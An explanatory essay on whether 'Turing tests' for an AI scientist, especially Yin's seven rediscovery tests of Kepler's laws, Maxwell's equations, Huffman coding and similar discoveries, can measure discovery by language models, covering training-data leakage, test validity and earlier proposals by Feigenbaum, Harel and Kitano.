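# Can a Turing test for an AI scientist measure scientific discovery by language models?

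## What is a Turing test for an AI scientist supposed to measure?

A Turing test for an AI scientist tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can make scientific discoveries, as opposed to solving problems whose answers people already have. An *AI scientist* here means an AI system meant to carry out research with little or no human direction. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (Yin, 2024) proposes seven such tests, including one that asks the system to work out Kepler's laws of planetary motion from positions in the night sky. Other proposals include the Einstein Test, which asks the system to come up with the theory of relativity.

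Yin wanted a separate test because AI systems had learned to solve coding and competition mathematics problems by training on enormous numbers of similar problems. He thought that discovering something no one had taught them was different. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so failing a discovery test would now be weak evidence by itself that they can't make discoveries.

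### The imitation game

These tests are modeled on a thought experiment in Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and wanted to replace it with one that an experiment could answer. In his game, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with both, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

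The newer tests borrow Turing's idea of judging a machine by its performance rather than its inner workings. Turing explicitly wanted to allow machines whose own builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, which is a fair description of today's AI systems.

Most of the newer tests do not require the machine to pretend to be human. Turing conceded that his game was hard on machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what humans do. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it would not matter for a machine that played well. Losing the game would therefore be much weaker evidence about whether a machine can think than winning it would be. A test that requires an achievement, such as deriving a law of planetary motion,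 avoids this particular unfairness because the law is right or wrong whoever derives it.

Turing also answered an objection about originality. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions to originate anything", and a later variant holds that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. That works well enough against a blanket denial, but an examiner who wants to credit a machine with an idea still has to know what the machine was taught. For a language model, that includes a large part of everything people have written.

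### What a language model has already read

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its core is a neural network, a layered set of simple calculations whose results depend on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the network predicts each next piece of text in a huge collection, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right prediction more likely. In *post-training*, developers use worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers to turn the result into a useful assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it trained a model released in September 2026 on a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

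The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which no text is meant to be in a model's training data. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists this training data cutoff separately from a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives a reliable cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data in July 2025. Anyone testing Haiku on a result from April 2025 would need to use the July date, because its training data may include the result.

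Many tests use an *agent*, which is a language model plus software that lets it act. The model writes an instruction, such as a program to run or a phrase to search for, and the software carries it out and returns the output. The model then uses that output to write its next instruction, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Running programs lets an agent analyse data and run simulations, as research requires, but a web search tool also lets it look up the answer.

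*Leakage* occurs when information about the target discovery reaches the model through training data, tools, prompts or graders. It matters because a model can produce the same statement of Kepler's laws by recalling them or by deriving them, so the statement alone doesn't show that the model discovered anything. Yin points out that a great discovery becomes common sense, and that later facts and technologies that depend on it appear throughout the written record, so no general training set can leave it out. His tests therefore bar any training on human knowledge.

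### The parts of a discovery

Even if leakage were solved, it would be unclear what a system has to do to count as having discovered something, because people use the word "discovery" for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* gives a narrow sense, the "eureka moment" of a new insight, and a broad one, successful science as a whole. In 1840, William Whewell took a broad view, in which a discovery comprises a "happy thought", the development of that thought until it binds the known facts together, and its verification. Most later philosophers used the word more narrowly and treated verification as separate from discovery.

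An AI system is easier to judge if we separate scientific discovery into four parts: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, testing it, and recognising that the result matters. Forming a hypothesis often involves *abduction*, which means inferring a new hypothesis that would explain a surprising observation.

History shows that a person can do one of these parts without the rest. Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, describes the discovery of oxygen. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas that red oxide of mercury gives off when heated, and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later, after more tests, he decided it was ordinary air with less than its usual share of phlogiston, the substance that chemists of the time believed burning bodies released. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had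 concluded that the gas was a distinct species and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted. Kuhn argues that discovery requires both observing something new, as Priestley did, and recognizing what it is, as Lavoisier did, so it is a process with no single moment and often no single owner. X-rays are a starker example. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing when it should not have, and spent seven weeks finding out why. At least one other investigator had already seen the same glow without discovering X-rays.

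A test can do some of these parts for the system. When Yin gives an agent a library of celestial coordinates and checks whether it arrives at Kepler's laws, the examiner has already chosen the question, selected the relevant data and decided that the answer is important. The agent still has to form a hypothesis and check it, which is a substantial share of what Kepler did. But passing would not show that the agent would have chosen planetary motion as a problem worth years of work. The agent might also make a mistake like Priestley's, fitting the correct curve to the planets but treating it as just one regularity among hundreds.

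### New to its maker, or new to history

In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, the British philosopher Margaret Boden (2010) calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She points out that "new" has two meanings. An idea is *psychologically* creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it first. It is *historically* creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before.

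*Creativity in a Nutshell* illustrates psychological creativity with a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, but she thought of it herself. Röntgen was creative in the historical sense when he concluded that an unknown kind of ray was crossing his laboratory, because nobody had reached that conclusion before. Anything historically new is also new to its maker, so historical creativity is a special case of psychological creativity.

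Boden adds that the girl's claim would be much weaker if an adult had been talking around the topic with her, encouraging her to speak in images and dropping one or more of the key ideas into the conversation. A prompt can weaken a language model's claim in the same way. Novelty is also harder to establish for a model. It is plausible that a particular twelve-year-old has not read *Macbeth*, but not that a model trained on a large part of the internet hasn't, so the examiner has to arrange for the model's idea to be "new to its maker" and then demonstrate that it is.

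### Three kinds of test

A *rediscovery test* asks an AI to make a discovery humans have already made, without access to it. It tests for Boden's psychological novelty. Marking is comparatively easy because the examiner knows the answer, and the result is already known to be important. The weakness is that the answer is in print, so the AI may have seen it. Yin compares rediscovery to beating an amateur at the board game Go, and a new discovery to beating the best player in the world. He suggests starting with rediscovery and expects, largely on the basis of this analogy, that a system able to pass most of his tests would eventually make new discoveries.

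Other tests ask scientists to read a system's hypotheses or papers and rate them, ideally without knowing which ones a machine wrote. These tests stay closest to Turing's original set-up. They can also assess parts of discovery that a rediscovery test supplies in advance, because a reader can judge whether the question was worth choosing and whether the result matters. But readers disagree. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, argues that the words "novel" and "useful" are less precise than they seem, and that researchers judge each other's work partly by beauty and fashion. Boden expects the most disagreement over the most radical ideas, whose value even fellow scientists may find difficult to see. Kuhn gives the example of Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists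 of his time, who at first pronounced X-rays an elaborate hoax. Expert panels may therefore be least reliable when judging the most original discoveries.

A *prospective test* requires historical novelty, meaning a result nobody has yet found. RAND's commentary argues that a system cannot simply pull a truly novel prediction out of its training data, and that later laboratory confirmation would provide objective evidence that the prediction was correct. This argument holds only if the result is new. If there were *prior art*, meaning earlier work, published or not, that already contained the result, the prospective test would become a rediscovery test without anybody noticing.

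It is also not enough for a finding to be new and correct. According to the commentary, anyone can combine a few well-known facts into a correct finding that no one has written down, but it is hard to find one that is interesting and important. Using a problem that researchers have long wanted to solve avoids this difficulty because its importance is already established, but then people chose the question. When a researcher and a model have exchanged ideas, it may also be difficult to tell how much of the credit belongs to the model.

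### Construct validity, false passes and false fails

Social scientists use the term *construct* for something that can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models and contrasts them with a person's height, which can be measured with a ruler. The ability to discover is also a construct. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

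A standard way to check what a test measures is to compare its scores with scores on other tests. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. If systems' scores on rediscovery tests closely tracked their scores on questions about the history of science, that would be a strong hint that the rediscovery tests measured recall.

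Many existing tests of language models don't establish what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such tests from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that their test was valid. About 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, and almost half of those definitions were contested. The paper recommends that when an ability has several parts, a test should measure each one separately. Discovery plainly has several parts, and a single verdict of "passed" doesn't show which of them the system supplied.

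A test's validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean and colleagues consider a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. The same caution applies to Yin's proposal. He writes that passing a majority of his tests would indicate significant progress towards an AI scientist, but also that an agent which finishes such a test unaided "qualifies as a scientist and can conduct scientific research on its own". A score could be good evidence of progress and still be far from enough to show that the agent is a scientist.

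A test can mislead in two ways: it can pass a system that lacks the ability to make discoveries (a *false pass*) or fail one that has it (a *false fail*). Computer programming offers clear examples of both errors because mistakes there are easy to identify. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a popular set of 500 problems in which a model has to repair real software and hidden tests check the repair.

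- **False pass.** In one problem the hidden tests required a setting named `edit_only`, which the problem description never explicitly asked for. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 passed anyway. Its written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later release of the same software.
- **False fail.** In another problem the hidden tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. Many repairs that worked perfectly well failed because they did not include a function of that name.

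Errors like these were common. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. The share across all 500 problems is probably lower, since the reviewers did not check the problems the model solved consistently. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Some tests rejected correct work, and others checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass.

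In those tests, a program does the marking and people agree on what the software ought to do. Discovery is harder to mark. A system could falsely pass by reciting Kepler's laws from memory. If an agent worked out the laws of electromagnetism in a notation no textbook uses, a grader looking for Maxwell's four equations could wrongly fail it. Yin accepts "equivalent forms" of the equations, which is the right rule, but somebody still has to recognise the equivalence.

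## What do the seven tests proposed in 2024 require?

Yin published his seven tests in May 2024 as a proposal with sample code, and did not report testing any system on them. Since then, nobody appears to have tested a system on all seven or published a detailed reply. Several groups have built programs that make one of the seven discoveries under easier rules, and their results help show what makes the tests difficult.

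### The rules

Yin chose the discoveries by three criteria. Each had to be the key to an important discovery in the development of science. A system had to be able to make it entirely by digital means. To guard against leakage, the data or software needed had to fit within a well-defined scope, such as one dataset or one set of interactive libraries.

These criteria rule out chemistry, biology and geology, although Yin counts them among the most important disciplines. He argues that they either require physical experiments or offer too few observations, and that a system working in them would need outside knowledge that might contain the answer. Physical experiments can be automated, however. Yin describes Adam, a "robot scientist" from 2009 that measured the growth of yeast with different genes deleted and chose experiments likely to refute many hypotheses at once. Adam identified the functions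 of several genes, but it started from a model of yeast metabolism that biologists had built, which is the kind of help Yin wants to exclude.

Despite the ban on training with human knowledge, an agent may use SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, NumPy, a Python library for numerical calculation, and any dataset that contains no clues to the discovery. For the first two tests, Yin also suggests PySR, which performs *symbolic regression*, a search through possible formulas for one that fits the data. To pass overall, an agent must pass a majority of the seven tests, which means at least four.

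Yin proposes testing AI scientists on old discoveries partly because new ones are harder to make, which is also the reason for his comparison with Go. New discoveries would also be harder to judge, because people would disagree about their importance and struggle to measure how much humans had helped. A fixed target and a fixed set of tools avoid both problems. Yin compares this setup with ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that gave computer vision researchers a common benchmark.

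That second reason is weaker now. The AI systems that solved famous open problems in mathematics had trained on huge amounts of human writing. Yin's rules forbid that training, so today's language models can't pass his "easier" tests, even though they can make some new discoveries.

| Test | What the agent gets | What it must find | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heliocentric model | AstroPy, a library that gives the position in the sky of any observable object at any moment | The rules behind the planets' movements | Kepler's three laws, and the conclusion that all planets orbit the Sun (that the Earth does too is a bonus) |
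| Laws of motion | A library that controls the video game Minecraft | How objects move | The law of inertia, and the law of acceleration for gravity only |
| Vibrating string | Software that gives the position of every point on a string, for many starting conditions | The equation of the string's motion | The wave equation, with any positive constant in place of the squared wave speed |
| Maxwell's equations | A simulator of electric charges and their fields | The laws connecting electricity and magnetism | "Some or all" of the four equations, or equivalent forms |
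| Initial value problem | Many differential equations with their numerical solutions, plus SymPy and NumPy | A general method for solving such equations | Accuracy at least equal to the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method |
| Huffman coding | A large body of text and functions for handling bits | A way to store the text in as little space as possible, with a fixed string of bits for each character | Huffman coding |
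| Sorting | Many lists of integers with their sorted versions, and a Python environment | A program that sorts | Expected running time that grows no faster than *n* log *n* for *n* numbers |

### Kepler's laws from the night sky

Kepler's first law is that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The second is that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The third is that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun (strictly, half the ellipse's longest diameter).

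The third law is easy to check. If we measure time in Earth years and distance in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, Mars has a period of 1.881 and a distance of 1.524. The square of 1.881 is about 3.54, and so is the cube of 1.524. For Jupiter, with a period of 11.86 and a distance of 5.203, both come to about 141. A symbolic regression program given the planets' periods and distances should find this rule quickly.

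But an observer of the night sky sees only the direction of each planet, not its distance, and sees it from a moving Earth. To get the figure 1.524, an astronomer has to suppose some arrangement of the Sun, the Earth and Mars and then work out the distance by geometry. That supposition is the central abduction in the discovery. Yin suggests that an agent might fit formulas to the objects' paths and then simplify the formulas, but this does little to explain where the supposition would come from.

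AstroPy could accidentally reveal the central idea of the test to an agent that browsed its list of functions, because the library includes coordinate systems centred on the Sun, one of them called `HeliocentricTrueEcliptic`. An examiner would have to hide most of the library and let the agent see only directions from the Earth. Yin's sample code also needs some repair. It looks up Betelgeuse, which is a star, and requests its height above the horizon without specifying a place on Earth to observe from.

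The marking scheme also makes the Earth's motion an optional bonus, although Yin says in his introduction that the test requires groundbreaking conjectures, such as that the Earth is similar to the planets. The sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe had the planets circling the Sun while the Sun circled a stationary Earth, and this arrangement can produce exactly the same directions in the sky as a heliocentric model. An agent that arrived at Brahe's system with elliptical orbits would therefore pass the Heliocentric Model Test without concluding that the Earth orbits the Sun.

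The closest later attempt is by Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*. They gave a neural network the directions of the Sun and Mars seen from the Earth, at weekly intervals over Copernicus's lifetime. The network had to compress a starting pair of directions into a few internal numbers, learn an equation for how those numbers change, and use it to predict the directions at 50 successive moments. Two internal numbers were enough. They were combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars seen from the Sun, and changed at a constant rate.

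This is impressively close to Copernicus's step, but it isn't Kepler's, because both simulated planets moved in perfect circles at constant speed and there were no ellipses to find. The researchers also recognised the Sun-centred angles by comparing the internal numbers with the true angles. Somebody who didn't already know the answer would have had two unlabelled quantities and a good set of predictions.

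*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a network that does represent Mars's path as an ellipse. It can do so because its designers built in an elliptical orbit and the geometry linking positions in space to observed angles. Even then, it most clearly tracks a stable departure from a circle and doesn't faithfully reconstruct every detail of the orbit. According to the paper, a more powerful network could plausibly do this with less built-in structure.

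Yin is right to require the laws themselves and not just accurate forecasts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a model on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' future paths accurately. The researchers then tested which assumptions the model relied on when it learned related tasks, and found little tendency toward Newtonian mechanics. A test that rewarded prediction alone would have wrongly passed this model.

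Programs designed to output equations get further. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) applied one such program to 30 years of daily positions for 308 asteroids. The program recovered the equal-areas law and a force that weakens with the square of the distance, but unlike an agent under Yin's rules, it started with calculus.

### Laws of motion in Minecraft

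Yin proposes that an agent should find the laws of inertia and acceleration in Minecraft, a game whose world consists mostly of cubic blocks, by changing the mass of blocks, applying forces and observing the trajectories. Under the law of inertia, an object keeps its speed and direction unless a force acts on it. Yin asks for only a limited form of the law of acceleration, which describes how gravity changes an object's velocity.

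The game is a poor place to look for these laws. Yin's sample code puts a stone block in the air ten units above the player, waits one second and then calls the function `getBlock`, supposedly to get the block's position. But according to Stuff about Code's *Minecraft API*, a reference guide to the library, `getBlock` returns the type of block at the coordinates the user enters. The code would therefore print the original coordinates and the number 1, which stands for stone, and could not track a block that moved.

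The stone wouldn't have moved anyway, because most solid blocks in Minecraft aren't affected by gravity, according to the Minecraft Wiki. The library also has no function for setting an object's mass or applying a force to it.

An agent could work around some of this. Sand and gravel do fall, according to another Minecraft Wiki, and the agent could time how long they take to land from different heights. It could also lift the player into the air with one function and track the fall with another. But it would then have to account for drag. *change block gravity*, a discussion on a forum for people who modify the game, quotes the code for dropped items. Every tick, or twentieth of a second, the game subtracts 0.04 from the item's vertical velocity and then multiplies the result by 0.98.

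Without that multiplication, an item falling from rest would reach 16 metres per second after one second and 80 after five, counting a block as one metre. With it, the item reaches about 13 and 34, and can never exceed 39.2. A bug report on the tracker of Mojang, the game's developer, gives the same limit for falling TNT. An item in the air also loses 2 per cent of its sideways speed per tick, so after one second only two-thirds of that speed is left.

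An agent that reported this accurately would say that moving objects slow down by themselves. An examiner with Newton's laws on the answer sheet would mark that wrong, which would be a false fail. An agent that announced the law of inertia after watching objects slow down might well be repeating something it had read. The discovery is still possible with drag, since Galileo worked out how objects would move without friction. But he could polish his surfaces and compare the results, and this library has no control for reducing drag.

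A purpose-built set of experiments would be a better test than Minecraft. *AI-Newton* (2025) presents a system that starts without prior physical knowledge and defines its own concepts as it works through noisy data from a collection of physical experiments. It arrived at Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. Specialised software could therefore probably pass test two if the examiner replaced Minecraft with such a collection, although the people who supplied AI-Newton's experiments had also decided what was worth measuring.

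### Strings and fields without calculus

The wave equation for a vibrating string is

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²

where *u* is how far a point on the string has moved from its resting position, *t* is time, *x* is the distance along the string and *c* is the speed at which waves travel. The left side is the acceleration of the point. The right side measures how sharply the string bends there, so the equation means that a sharper bend springs back faster.

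Yin doesn't allow the agent any prior knowledge of calculus in this test. He points out that an agent with calculus could calculate the second derivatives and use symbolic regression for the rest. He wants the agent to come up with differentiation itself, "possibly through exploring a large variety of possible concepts". This is much harder than finding the equation, and it conflicts with his list of tools, because allowing SymPy or NumPy in its normal form would give the agent the concept it is supposed to invent. SymPy's `diff` function differentiates formulas, and other SymPy functions integrate them and solve differential equations. NumPy has a function that estimates slopes from a table of numbers.

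Removing those functions would still leave it unclear what should count as a pass. Suppose the agent has the string's height at regularly spaced points and times. Using only arithmetic, it could add a point's heights one time step earlier and one time step later, then subtract twice its present height. It could do the same with the present heights of the point's left and right neighbours, and find that the first result is always about the same multiple of the second. That rule predicts the string's motion well when the spacing is fine, and it becomes the wave equation as the spacing shrinks to zero. Yin accepts equivalent forms of Maxwell's equations but doesn't say whether he would accept this rule in place of the wave equation. I would count it as a discovery of the law but not of calculus, and a single pass or fail can't record that difference.

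Maxwell's equations describe how electric and magnetic fields relate to each other and to electric charges and currents. Two of them use *divergence*, which measures how much a field spreads out from a point, and two use *curl*, which measures how much it circulates around that point. Both are calculus operations, so Yin's ban also applies here.

Much of the difficulty comes from that ban, as an earlier program shows. In *TheoSea*, Stalzer and Ju (2017) simulated five measurements of the fields far from a radio antenna. They gave their program the two fields and a list of operations, including divergence, curl and rates of change over time, each with a complexity score. The program tried combinations, starting with the simplest, and checked whether any constants would make the terms cancel out in the data. In about a second on a laptop, it found Maxwell's equations for empty space, the wave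 equations of light and the correct speed of light.

The two simplest results, that both fields have zero divergence in empty space, took about a ten-thousandth of a second. Yin's detailed description requires only "some or all" of the equations, so even those two might count as a pass if the agent started with the right operations.

The program by Ibata and colleagues is more flexible, because it builds the structure of an equation instead of choosing terms from a fixed list. It can also handle Maxwell's equations, but its building blocks still include divergence and curl. Neither program is designed to invent the derivative, which is the step Yin cares about most.

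Even the strict version of the test would leave out part of the original discovery. The simulator Yin recommends, PyCharge, returns the electric and magnetic fields directly, whereas nineteenth-century physicists had to infer the idea of a field from the forces they observed. Stalzer and Ju list discovering the fields from forces as future work.

### Solving equations step by step

The last three tests require a method instead of a law of nature. They are easier to automate because an agent can score its own attempts by their error, the storage they use or the time they take.

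An *initial value problem* gives a starting value and a rule for how fast it changes, and the task is to calculate the value at a later time. For example, under the rule dy/dt = y, *y* always grows at a rate equal to its current size. If *y* starts at 1, Euler's method, from the eighteenth century, estimates its value after one step of length 0.1 by assuming that the starting rate of 1 holds for the whole step, which gives 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. The correct answer to seven decimal places is 1.1051709.

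The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method estimates the rate four times:

1. At the start, the rate is 1.
2. Using that rate to move half a step forward gives a value of 1.05, so the rate there is 1.05.
3. Repeating the half step with the rate 1.05 gives a better midpoint rate of 1.0525.
4. Using 1.0525 to take the full step gives a rate of 1.10525 at the end.

The method then averages the four rates, counting each of the two middle ones twice. The average is about 1.051708, and the new value is 1.1051708. Its error is roughly 60,000 times smaller than Euler's.

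Yin requires a method at least this accurate but doesn't limit how much calculation it can use. Euler's method would reach the same accuracy on this example if it divided the step into about 65,000 smaller ones. SymPy can also solve the equation exactly with a single command. To make the test meaningful, an examiner would have to limit how many times a method may evaluate the rate and remove the ready-made solvers.

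Yin sketches how an agent might first find Euler's formula by random exploration and later improve on it by averaging the rates at the start and end of the step. His formula for this improvement works directly only if the rate depends on *x* alone. In the general problem the rate also depends on *y*, and the agent doesn't yet know *y* at the end of the step. Runge-Kutta methods get around this by taking trial steps, but Yin's sketch doesn't cover how an agent would discover that method.

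Existing searches for new Runge-Kutta methods start after that point, looking for better numbers to put into a type of formula that people had already invented. *Systematic Discovery of Runge-Kutta Methods through Algebraic Varieties* (2011) looked for the most accurate methods with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best. *Discovering New Runge-Kutta Methods Using Unstructured Numerical Search* (2019) relied on conditions that the mathematician John Butcher had derived for a method to reach a given accuracy. *Optimizing 4th-Order Runge-Kutta Methods* (Goodship, Miralles-Pechuan and O'Sullivan, 2025) combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, to make fourth-order methods more efficient.

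### Huffman codes

Huffman coding saves space by giving common characters shorter codes than rare ones. Suppose a text uses only four characters, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Codes of equal length would need 2 bits per character. Huffman's method repeatedly joins the two least likely items. It first joins C and D into a pair with probability 0.25, then joins that pair with B to make 0.5, and finally joins the result with A. Each join adds one bit to the code of every character inside it, so A gets 1 bit, B gets 2, and C and D get 3 each. One possible set of codes is 0, 10, 110 and 111.

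The average length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. No code that allows the reader to recover the text can do better for these probabilities. (Yin describes the length of each code as inversely proportional to the character's probability, but that would make C's code four times as long as A's. In fact, halving the probability adds one bit.)

The agent's stated goal is to minimise storage while representing each character by a specific sequence of bits. Taken literally, this goal permits the codes 0, 1, 00 and 01, which average only 1.25 bits. These codes are useless because 00 could mean either AA or C. Yin expects the agent to discover that no code may be the beginning of another, so he must intend the text to be recoverable, but the instructions would need to include that requirement.

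Stating the goal helps the agent considerably, because it reveals that different codes are worth trying, that shorter is better and that each character should have its own code. For this discovery the help is historically fair, because David Huffman found his method in 1951 after his teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Robert Fano, set the problem as a term paper. Kepler, by contrast, had no assignment that told him what form his laws should take.

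Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, came close to running this test on language models. They gave three small models further training meant to suppress knowledge of 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, a method called *unlearning*. They then gave each model programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. Two models that reason at length before answering recovered Huffman coding in 93.8 and 99.2 per cent of trials without hints. The third, which does not reason at length, never did.

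The high scores are hard to interpret. One of the two successful models had solved the same problems in 94.5 per cent of trials before unlearning, and unlearning did not lower its score. Huffman coding may be easy enough to work out afresh, or the model may have retained its knowledge of it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning is not guaranteed to remove knowledge completely.

Their experiment gives clearer evidence that the wording of a task affects the result. The third model's success rate on Huffman coding rose from zero to 24.2 per cent with a general hint about the approach, and to 81.2 per cent with a step-by-step explanation. Yin's paper supplies code for several tests but no standard instructions for the agent, so two examiners could word the same test differently and get very different results.

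### Sorting

Yin asks for a sorting method whose running time grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, written as a Python program so that people can inspect it. Such a method needs about 10,000 comparisons to sort a thousand numbers, while bubble sort, a simpler method that repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers and swaps any that are out of order, needs about 500,000.

Yin wants an agent that knows Python's grammar but has never seen a program written by a human. It would write huge numbers of random programs, learn which ones sort short lists correctly and then learn to predict which will run fastest. Python's built-in `sorted` function is already fast enough to pass. Yin doesn't mention removing it, and an agent that writes random Python with the standard functions available could find `sorted` long before inventing a sorting method.

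The choice of building blocks also changes the difficulty. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) describes an attempt to evolve programs that sort integers. Bubble sort took only three statements when the author supplied a loop and a ready-made instruction to compare two numbers and swap them if necessary, but 11 or 12 with more basic instructions. Each program also earned partial credit for getting numbers close to their correct positions, which guided the search toward the answer. The benchmark in these experiments was bubble sort, a lower target than Yin's.

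Checking a program's speed and correctness also takes care. Zhao and colleagues timed a reference solution to each of their problems and rejected any submission that ran much slower. In one problem, a model had to find the number that makes up more than half of a list. One submission checked only 64 positions, chosen by a fixed formula. It passed every automatic test, although anyone who knew the formula could construct a list on which it would fail. The researchers caught the flaw by reading the accepted programs.

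Four passes make a majority, so a system could reach the pass mark by succeeding at all three algorithm tests and finding one of Maxwell's equations, without discovering anything about planets, motion or vibrating strings. Yin would take that as a sign that researchers were on the right track toward an AI scientist, but the result would mostly show that the system can improve a solution when a score is available.

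### Reporting a law without human language

A language model learns language from human writing, so under Yin's rules no existing language model can take the tests. Yin acknowledges this difficulty, but thinks researchers will probably still need large language models. He proposes training these models through exploration, much as a reinforcement learning system learns to play the video game StarCraft. But AlphaStar, the StarCraft system he cites, began by imitating human players.

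An agent without human language could report many of its results as equations in SymPy's notation or as working programs. That would be enough for the last three tests and probably for the tests on the string and Maxwell's equations. It is less clear how the agent would "conclude that all planets orbit the sun". It might submit a program that calculates each planet's position from an ellipse around the Sun, and leave the examiner to put the conclusion into words. Researchers could also relax the ban and train a model only on text written before the discovery.

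If the examiner has to interpret the output, the rules also need to limit how much the agent may submit. A symbolic regression program can produce thousands of formulas that fit some part of the data. An examiner who knows Kepler's third law could pick it out, but then the examiner, rather than the agent, would have recognised the law. Requiring the agent to submit a single formula would test whether it could tell the law from the other patterns it had found.

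## What other tests of machine discovery have been proposed?

Yin's test bans human knowledge, but other proposals let the machine learn what scientists know, or what they knew at some earlier date. These proposals differ mainly in how the result is judged. The oldest rely on expert opinion, and a recent one compares the machine's theory with a famous human one.

### Fooling an expert

*Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) proposes a version of the Turing test that tests only the quality of a machine's reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, pioneered *expert systems*, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to difficult problems. He thought Turing's original game mixed too many abilities together, because a machine as good as Einstein at creating physical theories would lose if it handled everyday language badly.

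The organisers choose three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a computer and a member of the US National Academies answer questions from a judge, also a member, who doesn't know which is which. The judge can set problems and ask for explanations or theories, and everyone may keep to the field's jargon. The computer passes if the judge in at least one field can't reliably pick it out.

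Feigenbaum's test doesn't require the computer to make a discovery, because nobody expects an eminent astrophysicist to make one during an interview. Feigenbaum also noticed that a machine much better than the experts would be easy to identify, because it would offer sound theories that no human had reached. It would therefore fail his test, although the newer tests look for such theories.

He would probably have objected to Yin's rules. His main lesson from decades of expert systems was that a machine needs extensive knowledge of a subject to perform well in it. He wrote that in a medical emergency he would want his colleagues to rush him to Stanford's medical school, not its mathematics department, however well the mathematicians reasoned.

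In 2005 David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, proposed a similar test for computer models of living things. He had in mind a complete model of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, covering its development and behaviour down to at least the level of individual cells. A team of biologists would question the model and the real worm, and the model would pass if they couldn't tell them apart. The organisers would have to hide obvious clues, such as the time a laboratory needs to run an experiment.

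Harel admitted that this was almost imaginary. A model could also pass by imitating the worm perfectly without offering any new explanation of it. But he did treat any pass as provisional. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories always remain open to refutation, he expected even a successful model to need changes as biologists learned more about the worm.

### A discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

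In *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (2016), Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who became chief executive of Sony AI, challenged researchers to build a system that could make a new biomedical discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), he extended the goal beyond biomedicine and set a deadline of 2050.

The challenge requires a system to do highly autonomous research and make discoveries at scale. The system must also choose its own topics and explain the value, methods and reasoning of its work in publications. The challenge therefore covers choosing a question and recognising that a result matters, which the designers of rediscovery tests usually do for the system.

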